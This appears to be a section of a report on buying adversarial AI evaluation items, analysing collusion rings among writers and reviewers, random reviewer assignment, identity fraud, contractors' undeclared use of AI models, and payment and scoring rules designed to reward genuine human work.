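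Peer comparison should probably decide only a small part of a reviewer's income, given the size of the swings in pay and the risk that reviewers rely on shared cues. A fee can cover their time, with occasional expert checks as the main incentive. The buyer can start by calculating peer scores without paying for them, and see whether reviewers with high scores also do well on the expert checks. If they don't, they may be agreeing on the wrong thing.

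The buyer cannot value a new item by comparing independent reports, because nobody else has written the same item, and the buyer would not want a duplicate anyway. The buyer can pay reviewers under the rules above to rate an item's originality or importance. But paying for agreement favours qualities that most reviewers recognise, and a question that exposes an unfamiliar weakness may not look special to anyone until models have been failing it for months.

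The buyer can still use reviewers' verdicts to decide what to pay the writer, alongside fresh tests of difficulty and a check for near-duplicates. This gives writers an incentive to produce whatever reviewers agree on. If reviewers have started approving items with long, well-formatted solutions, writers will soon learn to write those, and the reviewers' high rate of agreement will make the project seem to be going well.

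## Preventing collusion between writers and reviewers

Reviewers may also agree because they have colluded. Collusion here means a hidden arrangement that earns contractors money for flawed items or for work that nobody did, and it takes several forms.

| Form | Who gains | How they gain |
|---|---|---|
| A writer and a reviewer approve each other's items | Both of them | They earn fees on flawed items and skip the work of checking them |
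| Reviewers agree on a default answer | The reviewers | They collect fees, and any bonus for agreeing, without reading the items |
| One person holds several accounts | That person | They review their own items or collect several fees for one review |
| Writers share a template that beats the target model | Every writer who uses it | Each of them earns fees for the same discovery |
| A writer sells or reuses items | The writer and anyone who buys the items | They earn more than one fee for one piece of work |

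Known-answer checks catch reviewers who give a default answer, whether they planned it or drifted into an uninformative equilibrium. The checks are much less useful against a writer and a reviewer who collude, because the reviewer can judge every item carefully except that writer's.

Some information sharing is legitimate. A writer who tells colleagues that the model miscounts objects in crowded pictures helps the project, at least until the buyer has enough items of that kind. The contract should therefore state what writers may share.

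### What random assignment can do

Suppose three reviewers judge each item and the majority decides. Five of the 45 reviewers belong to a ring, a group that approves its members' items whatever their quality. If the buyer draws reviewers at random, the chance that the ring holds a majority is

$$\frac{\binom{5}{2}\binom{40}{1}+\binom{5}{3}}{\binom{45}{3}}=\frac{410}{14{,}190}\approx 2.9\%$$

In a specialist field with six qualified reviewers and a ring of two, the chance is 20%.

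The ring can also benefit without a majority. If honest reviewers each independently miss 20% of flaws, a flawed item gets past a panel of three about 10% of the time. With one ring member on the panel, only one of the other two has to miss the flaw, and the chance rises to 36%. The table takes every possible panel into account.

| Chance that a ring's flawed item passes | No ring | Ring of 5 among 45 | Ring of 2 among 6 |
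|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three | 10% | 20% | 44% |
| Majority of three, one from outside the pool | 10% | 16% | 30% |
| Majority of five | 6% | 14% | 39% |
| All three must approve | 1% | 2% | 7% |

In the small field, one honest outsider helps more than two extra reviewers from the pool, because a panel of five usually includes both ring members. Requiring all three reviewers to approve works best, but it produces more disputes. If each honest reviewer wrongly rejects 10% of sound items, 27% of sound items will need an adjudicator. At $180 per adjudication, that adds about $49 per sound item.

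The buyer should also send revised items back to the same panel. If a writer in the small field can submit a flawed item to three fresh majority-of-three panels, the item's chance of passing at least once rises from 44% to about 82%.

This protection disappears if reviewers choose their own items, as they do on some expert benchmarks, because two ring members can pick every item the ring submits. *Information Extraction and Manipulation Threats in Crowd-Powered Systems* (Lasecki, Teevan and Kamar, 2014) identifies the same weakness in crowdwork sites where workers choose tasks from a list, and recommends sending tasks to particular workers instead.

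Random assignment can give items to less suitable reviewers, but the loss may be modest. *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments* (Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) presents a method that limits the chance of any particular reviewer getting any particular paper. On data reconstructed from a 2018 AI conference, a limit of 50% preserved 90.8% of the best possible match between reviewers and papers. The method can also keep people from the same institution off the same panel.

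### Reviewing rings at conferences

The nearest documented case involving experts is peer review at computer science conferences, where many reviewers have also submitted papers. Reviewers "bid" on the papers they would like to review, and the organisers consider the bids when assigning papers. In *Communications of the ACM* in 2021, Michael Littman described a ring whose members told each other the titles of their papers, hid their connections and bid to review one another's work, sometimes from duplicate accounts. They then wrote very positive reviews. Some rings also threatened honest reviewers whose names they had discovered.

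Xing and Brian (2026) report in *Looking for Bidding Teammates* that strangers now recruit each other for such deals on WhatsApp, Telegram and X. In August 2026, the organisers of AAAI, a large AI conference, said they had received evidence suggesting that people were coordinating bids (AAAI, 2026). They banned authors who had bid on each other's papers from reviewing each other in the main assignment. They also discouraged reciprocal pairs that arose without bids, and promised to audit the reviews from any that remained.

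Nobody knows how common collusion rings are, because conferences don't publish the data. In Xing and Brian's simulation, a two-person deal raised a paper's chance of acceptance from 25.0% to 28.2%. Banning direct swaps removed only about a fifth of the assignments that simple colluding pairs wanted, and a ring of three could avoid the ban altogether. Random assignment worked better, cutting the most sophisticated colluders' success rate from 67% to 31% while honest reviewers kept 96.8% of their match quality.

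Random assignment also makes it harder for colluders to trust each other. When a colluder isn't assigned a partner's paper, the partner can't tell whether the colluder was unlucky or never bid for it. In simulations without random assignment, colluders could deter cheating by dropping a partner after three to five misses in a row, and the risk of losing a loyal partner stayed below 10%. With random assignment, they would have to tolerate at least seven misses to keep the risk that low, but tolerating more than five would let a partner profit by doing nothing.

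A buyer can create similar uncertainty by telling writers the panel's decision and reasons without showing how each reviewer voted. The buyer should also avoid labels such as "Reviewer 12" that stay the same from item to item.

### When a favour is worth returning

Xing and Brian show why colluders need this trust. Once a reviewer has a partner's paper, writing a dishonest review takes effort and risks punishment, while the reward depends on what the partner does separately. In a single exchange, each does best by breaking the deal. In a long partnership where nobody has to bid, colluders keep their promises only if

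$$\delta\ \ge\ \frac{\kappa+c_e}{b}$$

Here *b* is the value of a favourable review, *κ* is the expected penalty for giving one and *c*ₑ is the extra effort it takes. The discount factor *δ* measures how much a colluder values the next exchange compared with this one, allowing for the chance that the partnership ends first.

This barrier is weaker for evaluation data because approving an item unread saves effort. Suppose careful review costs a reviewer $60 in time and effort, so *c*ₑ is −$60. If a flawed item would earn $200, one dishonest vote on a panel of three is worth about $51, because it raises the chance of approval from 10% to 36%. Suppose also that the reviewer has $600 in pay and future work at stake, and that audits cover one approved item in six and find the flaw in 70% of the flawed items they check. The expected penalty *κ* is then $70. Subtracting the $60 saved leaves a net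 cost of $10 per favour, so colluders will return favours if *δ* is above 0.2.

Collusion between a writer and a reviewer becomes unprofitable once the buyer audits about 27% of approved items, however patient the two are. In practice, the buyer would have to audit more, because honest reviewers also miss flaws and shouldn't lose their jobs over one mistake.

Separating writers from reviewers makes collusion harder because a reviewer who submits no items can't trade lenient reviews with a writer. The writer would have to offer cash instead, and a reviewer who has never met the writer has little reason to trust the offer.

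The conference cases show that experts will collude when the stakes are high and they can influence who reviews their work, but not how often paid contractors would. The harm may also differ. In the simulation, collusion pushed out 70 honest papers but barely changed average quality, because the papers that replaced them were almost as good. By contrast, a ring of contractors could get items with plainly wrong answer keys approved.

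### Copied answers and paid sabotage in crowd work

*Detecting Non-Adversarial Collusion in Crowdsourcing* (KhudaBukhsh, Carbonell and Jansen, 2014) studied 123 people who rated 20 products from 1 to 10 for a large e-commerce company. Thirty-six later admitted to colluding, in about six groups of two to 11 people. They had made small changes to their ratings, presumably to avoid detection. The sample had an unusually high share of colluders, so it doesn't show how common collusion is.

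The method subtracts each product's average rating, then flags pairs of people whose remaining patterns of high and low scores are very similar. It found 94.7% of the colluders, and 85.7% of the people it flagged were colluders. Those results imply that it also flagged about 7% of honest raters, unless some of them had copied and not admitted it. At the same error rates, in a pool of 1,000 people where only 5% were copying, it would flag about 47 colluders and 67 honest people.

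The method suits opinions about products, where honest people usually differ. KhudaBukhsh and colleagues warn that it may work less well on questions with a right answer, because careful people will all give it.

Lasecki and colleagues tested whether crowdworkers would sabotage someone else's task if a stranger paid them to. They recruited 1,140 people on Mechanical Turk. One task paid five cents and sent workers to a second five-cent task posted under a different name. When the first task's instructions were only to complete the second and report back, 73.8% of workers did so. When the instructions were to copy out the details from a realistic photograph of a credit card, 32.8% did. In another version, workers saw the clearly written word "length", but the first task's instructions were to type "sun", and 28% did.

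A follow-up, *The Cost of Asking Crowd Workers to Behave Maliciously* (2015), again found that about a third would hand over sensitive information, and that higher pay could double the share. The participants were anonymous people doing one-off jobs for a few cents, so the results are weak evidence about a chemist who would lose months of work at $90 an hour. But they suggest that a large bonus for each item increases the risk of bribery, because it gives a dishonest writer more money to offer.

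### Hidden names and outside reviewers

Hiding names makes bribery harder. In November 2025, a software bug exposed authors' and reviewers' names at another large AI conference, ICLR, and people circulated details of more than 10,000 papers. The organisers learned of possible collusion between authors and reviewers, and found that outsiders had harassed reviewers and offered them bribes. They froze discussions, restored the reviews to their state before the bug became known and gave every paper a new senior editor. A buyer should keep backups of its reviews so that it can restore them if names leak.

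Anonymity creates extra work even when it prevents collusion. A writer and a reviewer who could often settle a misunderstanding in a five-minute call may have to exchange messages through an editor instead. The editor should also standardise the wording and layout of items, because colluders can use an odd phrase to identify each other's work. Someone then has to check that the editing hasn't changed the answer.

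Reviewers from another supplier are less likely to know the writers, but the buyer has to pay a second company's margin and train its staff. The suppliers may also recruit from the same pool. Tech Policy Press's *Data Work Is Too Secretive* describes an investigation that found 18 data-work suppliers serving Amazon. One of them, Appen, served every large technology company in the study except Google, which had ended its contract. The buyer should ask both suppliers to check that nobody is both a writer and a reviewer on the project.

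### One person with several accounts

Random assignment works only if each account belongs to a different person. If each of the five ring members in the earlier pool held three accounts, the ring would control 15 of 55 accounts and hold a majority on about 18% of panels instead of 2.9%.

Checking email addresses isn't enough to confirm a reviewer's identity. Shah, Bok and colleagues (2025) report in *Identity Theft in AI Conference Peer Review* that OpenReview, which runs peer review for many conferences, found 94 fake profiles that researchers had created in other people's names to review their own papers. All 94 had verified email addresses, 92 of them from reputable universities. In many cases, the researchers had exploited university systems that let members and visitors create extra addresses under other names. Shah and colleagues recommend linking reviewers to their earlier publications,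 having known researchers vouch for newcomers and looking closely at accounts created just before a deadline.

Data companies have payment records that conferences lack, but people can still sell their accounts. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* found a black market in accounts on several data-work platforms, including Outlier, which supplied reviewers for Humanity's Last Exam. The report doesn't connect the sales to that project.

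Stricter checks also create privacy risks. Workers have sued Mercor over the collection and exposure of their personal data, as Bindley (2026) reported in the *Wall Street Journal*. A short video call about a recent review may be a better check than another copy of a passport, because it tests whether the person on the call did the work.

### Prizes from a fixed pool

Writers who compete for a fixed sum and review each other's items can earn more by rejecting good work. Suppose a buyer divides $10,000 equally among 100 accepted items, and one writer has 20 of them. If that writer gets ten of the other writers' items rejected, the writer's share rises from $2,000 to about $2,222. If the buyer instead paid a fixed price per item, those rejections would not increase the writer's pay.

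*On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding* (Jecmen, Shah and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Balietti and colleagues in which people reviewed strategically when they were competing with those they reviewed. Paying a fixed price per item removes that motive but makes the total cost less predictable, so the buyer may need to limit how many items it commissions.

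### Why innocent work can look suspicious

Honest experts often agree because they are good at the job. Two reviewers who are each right 80% of the time, as in the earlier example, agree 68% of the time. If each is right 95% of the time, they agree about 90% of the time. Shared mistakes are stronger evidence of copying, but people who learned from the same textbook may make the same mistake independently.

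A collusion detector therefore needs a realistic model of how honest people behave. *Collusion Detection and Ground Truth Inference in Crowdsourcing for Labeling Tasks* (Song, Liu and Zhang, 2021) applies a detection method to 39 people who had each judged which of two similar blue birds appeared in each of 108 pictures. Under the assumption that all honest workers were equally accurate, the method flagged 446 of the 741 possible pairs as colluding. It flagged 305 when accuracy could vary from person to person, and none when each person's accuracy could also depend on the type of bird. The last version also identified the birds most accurately, at 88% correct, so the earlier flags were probably false.

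Conference data poses the same problem, because specialists naturally want to review each other's papers. Jecmen, Shah and colleagues added simulated collusion rings to two realistic sets of bids. When ten colluders all bid on each other's papers, the best detector's list of suspects overlapped with the true ring by only 31% on average.

Unusual approval rates can also arise by chance. A reviewer who approves 70% of items has a 1.4% chance of approving all 12 from an average writer. Among 500 such pairs, about seven will have perfect records by luck, and some writers are better than average. If three reviewers are drawn from 45 for each item, a writer would have to submit about 180 items before a particular reviewer had seen 12 of them. The buyer can make a better comparison by looking at how other reviewers judged the same writer's items.

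Similarity between items is just as hard to interpret, because writers who follow the same guide may copy its example's layout, and writers who use the same AI model may produce similar wording. The buyer should first measure how similar items are when their writers have never had contact. To look for a shared trick, the buyer can show the target model one item with its solution, then test the model on the others. If the model now solves most of them, they may depend on the same weakness. Reused items are harder to catch, because the buyer can search the web and its own archive but not another company's private data.

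### Giving accused workers a hearing

A suspicious pattern is a reason to investigate. *CABAL* (2026), a simulation study of conference collusion, recommends combining evidence from bids, assignments and reviews, and warns against treating these signals as direct evidence of misconduct. *Detecting Collusion in Peer Review* (2026) suggests keeping suspected ring members from reviewing each other's borderline papers. Similarly, a buyer can stop sending a suspected writer's work to the suspected reviewer while it investigates, without stopping their other work or withholding pay that isn't in dispute.

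The buyer needs evidence that doesn't depend on the pattern that raised suspicion. It can mix ten of the writer's items that the suspected reviewer approved with ten other items, and send them all to experts who don't know about the accusation. Suppose the experts find flaws in six of the suspected pair's items. An honest reviewer who misses 20% of flaws would miss all six less than once in 10,000 cases, if the mistakes are independent. If the six items share a subtle problem, the mistakes aren't independent, so it matters whether other reviewers missed that problem too. At $180 per item, this test costs $3,600, so the buyer should save it for serious cases.

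The buyer should tell an accused worker which items are in question and what looks wrong, and allow about a week for a reply. The buyer can keep the detector's exact thresholds secret so that colluders don't learn how to avoid it. The worker can show that they worked independently through drafts, calculations and notes, or in a half-hour call with an expert, which costs $90 if the buyer pays both people $90 an hour. Neither the person who raised the accusation nor anyone who benefits from withholding the pay should make the final decision.

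## Handling items written with the help of AI models

Writers who have never been in contact may submit near-identical items because they asked the same AI model for a draft. Contractors also use models to solve questions, polish their wording, search for versions that defeat the target model and review other people's work, and each use affects the items differently.

| Use of the model | Difficulty | Correctness | Variety | Secrecy |
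|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting an item | Drafts are often easier than people's items | Many drafts are sound, but some need repair | Drafts resemble each other | The model's provider receives the draft |
| Solving it to get the key | Easy items can look hard | The model's mistakes enter the key | Little effect | The provider receives the question and the key |
| Polishing the language | A changed phrase can make an item easier or harder | Improves, unless the meaning changes | Wording becomes more alike | The provider receives the finished item |
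| Searching for variants | Rises on the buyer's test, sometimes by luck | Ambiguous versions are more likely to pass | Many versions share one weakness | The provider receives every version |
| Reviewing | Reviewers may reject items for being hard | Mistakes the model also makes get through | Unusual items may be rejected | The provider receives the item, key and solution |

### Keys, variants and reviews

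Taking the answer key from a model does the most damage. Suppose a writer gets the key from one model and the buyer tests the item on another, equally accurate model. The item passes the filter only if the two models disagree. Because they are equally accurate, the first model alone is right on as many questions as the second alone. At least half of the items that pass therefore have wrong keys, however often the models make the same mistakes. If each model is right 90% of the time, their mistakes are independent and two wrong answers never match, 53% of the items that pass have wrong keys. If the key model is instead right 97% of the time, about 24% still do.

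A model is much more useful for checking a key the writer has already worked out. If the model's answer differs from the key, the writer has a reason to rework the problem.

Automating the search for variants makes retrying much easier. If the target model must fail three times out of three, a writer needs about 1,000 tries to get through an item that the model solves 90% of the time, which is too much work to do by hand for $200. But a script can ask a model for rewordings and test them overnight, and at five cents per try, the writer spends $50 to earn $200. This is another reason to base pay on fresh samples and to limit how many items each writer can submit.

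The target model has already failed every item that reviewers see. If a reviewer asks that model for the answer, its answer will usually differ from the key, whether the key is right or wrong, so objections based on it give the buyer almost no information about the key. If the reviewer instead shows the model the key and the written solution, the model may agree even when the key is wrong, because a plausible solution can mislead a model as easily as a person.

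Using a model to polish an item's wording carries the least risk. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, who most often named editing or correcting grammar as acceptable help for crowdworkers. But the paper also cites evidence that light editing by a model can change what a text means. In a mathematics question, changing "at least two" to "two" may change the answer, so the writer should solve the question again after polishing.

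### Items pasted into outside chatbots

A writer who pastes an item into a personal chatbot account sends it to another company. Depending on the account's terms, that company may store the conversation and train future models on it. People may also read it. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that OpenAI has hundreds of contractors reading and rating real ChatGPT conversations.

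Suppose 10% of a test's items and answer keys reach one company's training data this way. If its next model solves all of those items and 40% of the rest, it will score 46% instead of 40%. Rival models' scores won't rise, so the leak also distorts the ranking.

Testing an item on the target model sends the question to that model's provider, so banning chatbots doesn't entirely remove the risk that a provider will keep items or train on them. The buyer needs an agreement that the provider won't do either. The buyer can then give writers an assistant under the same terms and keep a record of how they use it.

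### Can models write the items themselves?

Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, used a 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo to write new versions of two human-written reading tests. CondaQA tests whether a reader understands what a negative statement implies, and DROP tests reasoning about quantities. The instructions written for human crowdworkers worked badly, so the researchers wrote new ones, generated eight questions per passage and filtered them with further model calls. In the end, 72.8% of the CondaQA questions and 88.7% of the DROP questions followed the guidelines.

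All 16 DROP questions in the last pilot were valid. A process that writes valid questions 88.7% of the time will produce 16 valid questions out of 16 in about 15% of pilots, and the chance of seeing such a pilot is higher for someone who keeps adjusting the instructions until one succeeds. A buyer should therefore judge an AI drafting process on a new, larger sample.

The researchers also had the model make small edits to the passages, meant either to change the answer or to test whether a reader noticed a rewording. Language researchers generally preferred the model's edits to people's because the model's followed the guidelines better. But the human edits were harder for models, and models ranked differently on the two versions. A buyer who paid according to reviewers' ratings could therefore pay more for the easier items.

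Models can also produce difficult problems by building them from simpler parts. *How to Get Your LLM to Generate Challenging Problems for Evaluation* (Patel, Reddy and Bahdanau, 2025) describes a way to do this with separate checks on each stage and no human involvement. The best models of early 2025 got 40% to 60% of the resulting document reading, programming and mathematics problems right. Low scores alone don't prove that the problems were sound, but checking each part is a better basis for an answer key than asking a model to solve the finished problem.

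### Assistants that help people write hard questions

The largest experiment with human writers is *Models in the Loop* (Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues, 2021). Crowdworkers on Mechanical Turk wrote questions about Wikipedia passages and highlighted the answers. The researchers randomly assigned each worker to one of 20 set-ups and collected 2,000 valid questions in each set-up. In some set-ups, an AI assistant suggested questions that the writer could accept, edit or reject. Three other workers checked each question, and in the adversarial set-ups a writer earned a bonus only if the question fooled the target model and passed the check.

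The table compares writers who had no assistant with writers whose assistant was trained on earlier adversarial questions. Every group except the first was trying to fool the model.

| Help for the writer | Median time per question | Valid questions that fooled the model | Time per valid fooling question |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, with no target model | 57 seconds | 0.6% | 3.2 hours |
| None | 62 seconds | 1.9% | 81 minutes |
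| Suggested questions, most likely first | 54 seconds | 3.1% | 41 minutes |
| Suggested questions, hardest for the model first | 64 seconds | 6.3% | 21 minutes |
| Suggested answers and questions, hardest first | 44 seconds | 9.5% | 11 minutes |

Writers who saw the assistant's hardest suggested questions took slightly longer per question than unaided writers, unless the assistant also chose the answer. The fastest group, at 38.5 seconds per question, saw the most likely questions along with suggested answers, but fooled the model less often than writers who saw the hardest questions.

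These gains create a problem for pay. In the last row, writers produce valid fooling questions about seven times as fast as unaided writers. With the same bonus per question, they would earn bonuses at that faster rate too, although the assistant has already found the weakness and the writer mostly decides whether the suggestion is sound. That decision is valuable, but the buyer should price it separately.

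*CulturalTeaming* (Chiu, Jiang et al., 2024) describes a smaller trial in which 45 people wrote multiple-choice questions about cultural customs. All could test their questions on GPT-3.5. A randomly chosen group also had a model that turned their ideas into questions, and hints from GPT-4 on how to make the questions harder. Drafting took 162 seconds with help and 183 without, not a significant difference. People with hints were more willing to keep improving a question, while those without tended to abandon it and start another.

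Nine models averaged 51.4% on the finished questions from the assisted group and 54.3% on those from the unassisted group. But GPT-4 Turbo did slightly better on the assisted questions (72.7% versus 71.7%), as did Claude 3 Opus, the other strong model in the test. The hints may have helped writers find weaknesses only in models weaker than the one that gave the hints. With 139 questions in one group and 113 in the other, even the largest gap for any model, about ten points, could be due to chance.

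Help from models can also lead writers to produce bad questions. Writers in the 2023 trivia contest could see models' answers as they typed, and Sung and colleagues found that some resorted to tricks that confused people as well as models.

### How many workers use AI

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) made the first widely cited estimate of language model use among crowd workers in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*. They asked people on Mechanical Turk to summarise medical abstracts, and estimated from keystrokes and an AI-text classifier that 33% to 46% had used a language model. A few weeks later, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, repeated the task on Prolific and found that about a third of workers had used one.

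Summarising is tedious for people and easy for models, so both figures probably overstate AI use in crowd work generally, and they are three years old. More recent estimates vary widely between sites. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) gave the same five-minute survey about drones to about 50 people on each site in July and August 2025. They flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk for copying the questions and pasting in outside text, pasting in every written answer, or admitting to using AI. The Prolific figure represents only four people, but *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* reports a similar rate, about 9% of 928 Prolific participants between May and July 2025, even though the researchers had tried to deter AI use.

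Surveys that ask about past behaviour give higher figures. *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate* (Zulkey, 2024) reports that about a third of online survey takers said they had used AI tools to answer questions. In Velutharambath and colleagues' survey, 44 of the 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowdworkers had noticed AI use. Those with more than five years' experience noticed it more often, which suggests that less experienced researchers were missing it.

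None of these studies covered experts writing test items. An expert paid $90 an hour gains more from each hour saved than a survey taker does, but also has more future work to lose.

### Dismissals on OpenAI projects

The best evidence about professional contractors is Cox's report for the news site 404 Media on 22 September 2026. It draws on internal documents and interviews with three anonymous contractors who worked on various OpenAI projects, some of which had more than 10,000 contractors. Two said people had lost their jobs for using AI. One said this happened "all the time", and that using AI was almost the only thing that would get someone removed immediately. Another contractor admitted to using AI for "a little boost" and shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work.

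Two of the contractors worked for Mercor. The company told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, and that it immediately removes any expert it confirms has done so.

One document forbids people who check other contractors' work to use GPTZero or any other AI detector, because such tools "are not reliable". They also may not use AI, including Grammarly and AI translation, to review work or write feedback. The document tells them to "judge the overall pattern, not one clue". The signs they look for include repetitive words, punctuation typical of AI and very fast work. They are told not to explain to a contractor why they suspect AI, since that would make AI use easier to hide. Contractors also post examples on Slack and ask each other whether AI wrote them, and one said the answer was usually yes.

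Judging the overall pattern is sensible because the individual signs are weak. In Xu and Malkin's survey, suspected AI users took a median of about ten minutes and other people about six, but the difference was not statistically significant. Two human raters did not suspect 11 people who had admitted using AI or whose keystroke data suggested it, and they suspected six people with neither sign. But keeping the reasons secret makes it hard for a wrongly accused contractor to respond.

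The contractors Cox describes mostly rated and critiqued ChatGPT's responses, work for which the buyer wants a person's own judgement. Writers of adversarial items might have more legitimate uses for a model. The report gives no count of dismissals, so we can't tell from it how common AI use was. A ban on AI doesn't guarantee careful human work either. A fourth contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, told Cox that they sometimes chose responses at random or deliberately picked the worst one.

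### Scoring agreement beyond the model's answer

Reviewers who all paste items into the same model will agree, so payment rules based on agreement reward them for using it. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to remove that reward. The buyer asks a model to answer each item, then scores two reviewers on how much they agree beyond what the model's answer would predict.

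The method extends Shnayder and colleagues' correlated agreement rule by comparing reports with chance separately for each answer *k* that the model gives:

$$\Delta_{ij}(k)=P(i,j\mid k)-P(i\mid k)\,P(j\mid k)$$

Here *P*(*i*, *j* | *k*) is how often one worker reports *i* and the other reports *j* on the same item, among items where the model's answer is *k*. Two reports count as a match if Δ is positive. The scoring follows the multi-task rule, except that workers lose points only for matches between reports on different items where the model gave the same answer.

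In the earlier example, 90% of items are sound and honest reviewers judge 80% of items correctly, which earns them 0.065 points per item under the ordinary multi-task rule. If the model is equally accurate and makes independent mistakes, reviewers who all copy it earn 0.38. Under the conditional rule, copying earns nothing, because every copier reports "sound" on all the items the model judges sound, so copiers match as often on different items as on the same one. Honest reviewers still earn 0.054, because they notice flaws that the model misses.

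This result depends on the buyer getting the same answers from the model as the copiers did. Zhang and colleagues prove two versions of the guarantee, and the stronger one covers almost any kind of cheating. However, it requires that a worker's AI answer add almost no information about the truth or about other workers' AI answers to what the buyer learns from its own model's answer. In tests with five models, this condition generally failed, even when everyone used the same model.

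The weaker guarantee covers people who do some items honestly and copy or guess on the rest. It requires that, after the buyer accounts for its own model's answer, two people's honest answers are still more closely related than two AI answers, or an AI answer and a person's. This condition usually held when the buyer used the same model as the cheaters, but on one set of preferences, two GPT-4 answers were still more closely related than two people's answers.

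For the main experiments, the researchers treated existing labels as honest work and replaced some workers with simulated cheaters. Up to 20% copied GPT-4, while others guessed or nearly always gave the most common label. The researchers used two datasets, one of 3,459 social media comments that people had labelled as hateful, offensive or toxic, and one of 10,461 comparisons between pairs of AI responses.

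On the comparisons, an honest worker outscored a cheater in 85% of random pairings under the new method and in 70% under ordinary correlated agreement. In the worst tenth of cheater mixes, these figures fell to at most 77% and 43%, respectively. On the three kinds of social media label, the new method's advantage was only one to two percentage points. Even at 85%, many honest people would score below some cheaters, so a low score justifies checking someone's work but not dismissing them.

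Workers can evade the method most simply by using a different model from the buyer's. The buyer can respond by running several models and using the worker's lowest score. A group of workers could also share an unusual prompt, so that their answers match in ways the buyer's copy of the model doesn't reproduce. Zhang and colleagues also show that workers can sometimes earn more by combining their own judgement with the model's, for example by reporting "flawed" if either finds a flaw. That takes as much work as answering honestly, so someone trying to save time has little reason to do it.

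Occasional copying is harder to catch. In the example, copying the model on a fifth of items would lower a reviewer's average score from 0.054 to 0.043. Scores on single items vary so much that the buyer would need about 3,000 items for that difference to equal even one standard error.

Like other peer comparisons, the method suits labels better than newly written items, which have no second version to compare. A new item may be valuable even if a model helped to write it. Zhang and colleagues suggest a rough extension to written reviews, in which a model rates each review on 19 features. The buyer then removes the pattern shared with an AI-written review and compares what remains. Their proofs don't cover this extension. They also warn that if models greatly outperform people, the method could reward the wrong kind of agreement, which makes it risky for items that few experts can solve.

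### The case for a ban and the case for declared use

A ban on AI help limits leaks and protects the independence of the test. If a model drafts the items, they are likely to reflect what it can already do, and every writer who uses it may explore the same ideas. In the 2023 Prolific study, AI-assisted summaries kept more of the essential keywords than human ones (40% versus 31%), but they were much more alike. Fourteen of the 120 researchers who answered Velutharambath and colleagues' question about acceptable use said that AI was never acceptable in crowd work. Some argued that if a model's output is good enough, there is no reason to pay people for it.

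Bans on AI use are hard to enforce, and trying to enforce them can make the work worse. In the Prolific study, directly asking people not to use AI and showing them the text as an image cut estimated AI use from 27.6% to 15.9%. The request also lowered the quality of the summaries that people apparently wrote themselves. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, at least 27.5% of participants still seemed to use AI, and 29.4% gave irrelevant or one-word answers. However, a polite request may have been enough on Prolific, where none of the 50 people who received one were flagged.

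Technical checks work best against complete automation. Prolific's checker identified all 125 surveys completed by AI and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*. However, Prolific's staff ran the test, and with only 124 human surveys, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 2%. The test also didn't cover people who ask a model for ideas and then type the item by hand.

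False alarms harm honest writers. Suppose an item pays $360 and takes four hours unaided, or an hour and a half with a banned model. Using the model saves two and a half hours, worth $225 at $90 an hour. If a writer also stands to lose $500 of future work, and a check catches 60% of AI use but wrongly flags 5% of honest items, the audit condition given earlier requires the buyer to check about 48% of items. An honest writer who submits 40 items would then have a 62% chance of being falsely accused at least once. With a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, that chance would be about 8%.

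Honest writers can lose money even if nobody accuses them. If half the items come from people who secretly use a model, the average item takes 2.75 hours. A buyer who sets the fee by that average will pay about $248 per item, so honest writers will earn $62 an hour and the others $165.

Allowing contractors to use AI models if they declare it avoids this problem, provided everyone can use the same tools. The buyer also learns which model helped, and can leave that model out of a ranking or look for its typical mistakes. Velutharambath and colleagues recommend giving examples of what is allowed, and recording the tool, the kind of help and how heavily the person relied on it. Sixty-one of the 120 researchers saw some uses as partly acceptable. Six mentioned help for people working in a second language, who would lose most from a ban on translation and grammar tools.

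Writers' declarations of AI use aren't reliable on their own. In the 2023 study, only 11 of the 31 people with the clearest signs of AI use admitted it. In Xu and Malkin's survey, none of the Prolific participants admitted it, despite a promise that the answer wouldn't affect their pay. Logs from an assistant that the buyer provides are better evidence, although they don't record what a writer does on another device.

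The rules for adversarial items can differ by task. Writers could use the buyer's AI assistant for language and ideas, as long as they disclose it and work out the answer key on their own. Reviewers should give their own answer before seeing any model's answer, since the buyer can run a model itself for much less than a reviewer's fee.

### Paying for what a person adds

Once a buyer allows contractors to use AI, paying for the quality of the finished work can mean paying people for what the model did. Yin and colleagues describe Bastani and Cachon's "human-AI contracting paradox," in which using accuracy rewards to keep people checking a model's work costs more as the model becomes more accurate. Planted errors help with reviewing because they give people something to find even when the model rarely makes mistakes.

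To value a writer's work, the buyer can first estimate what it would get without the writer. Suppose a model produces 100 drafts at negligible cost. The target model fails on 20 of them, but only five of those are sound. Sending all 20 to expert review at $180 each costs $3,600, or $720 per sound item. If a writer instead spends an hour on each of the 20 and submits six, including all five sound ones, review costs $1,080. The writer's judgement has saved $2,520 in review costs.

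A flat fee of $400 per sound item would not reward that judgement, because a writer could submit all 20 drafts unread and still earn $2,000. If the buyer also deducts $133 for each flawed item, a writer who submits everything earns almost nothing. The careful writer earns $1,867, or about $93 an hour, and the total cost including review is about $2,950. A writer with few items could earn little in some weeks under this rule, so the buyer should settle the deductions over a large batch and guarantee a minimum payment for the hours worked.

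To reward originality, the buyer can have several models generate items from the brief before the project starts, and record the weaknesses those items expose. A writer would then earn the ordinary fee for turning one of these drafts into a sound item, and a larger fee for finding a weakness the drafts missed.

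## Keeping effort and quality steady over a long project

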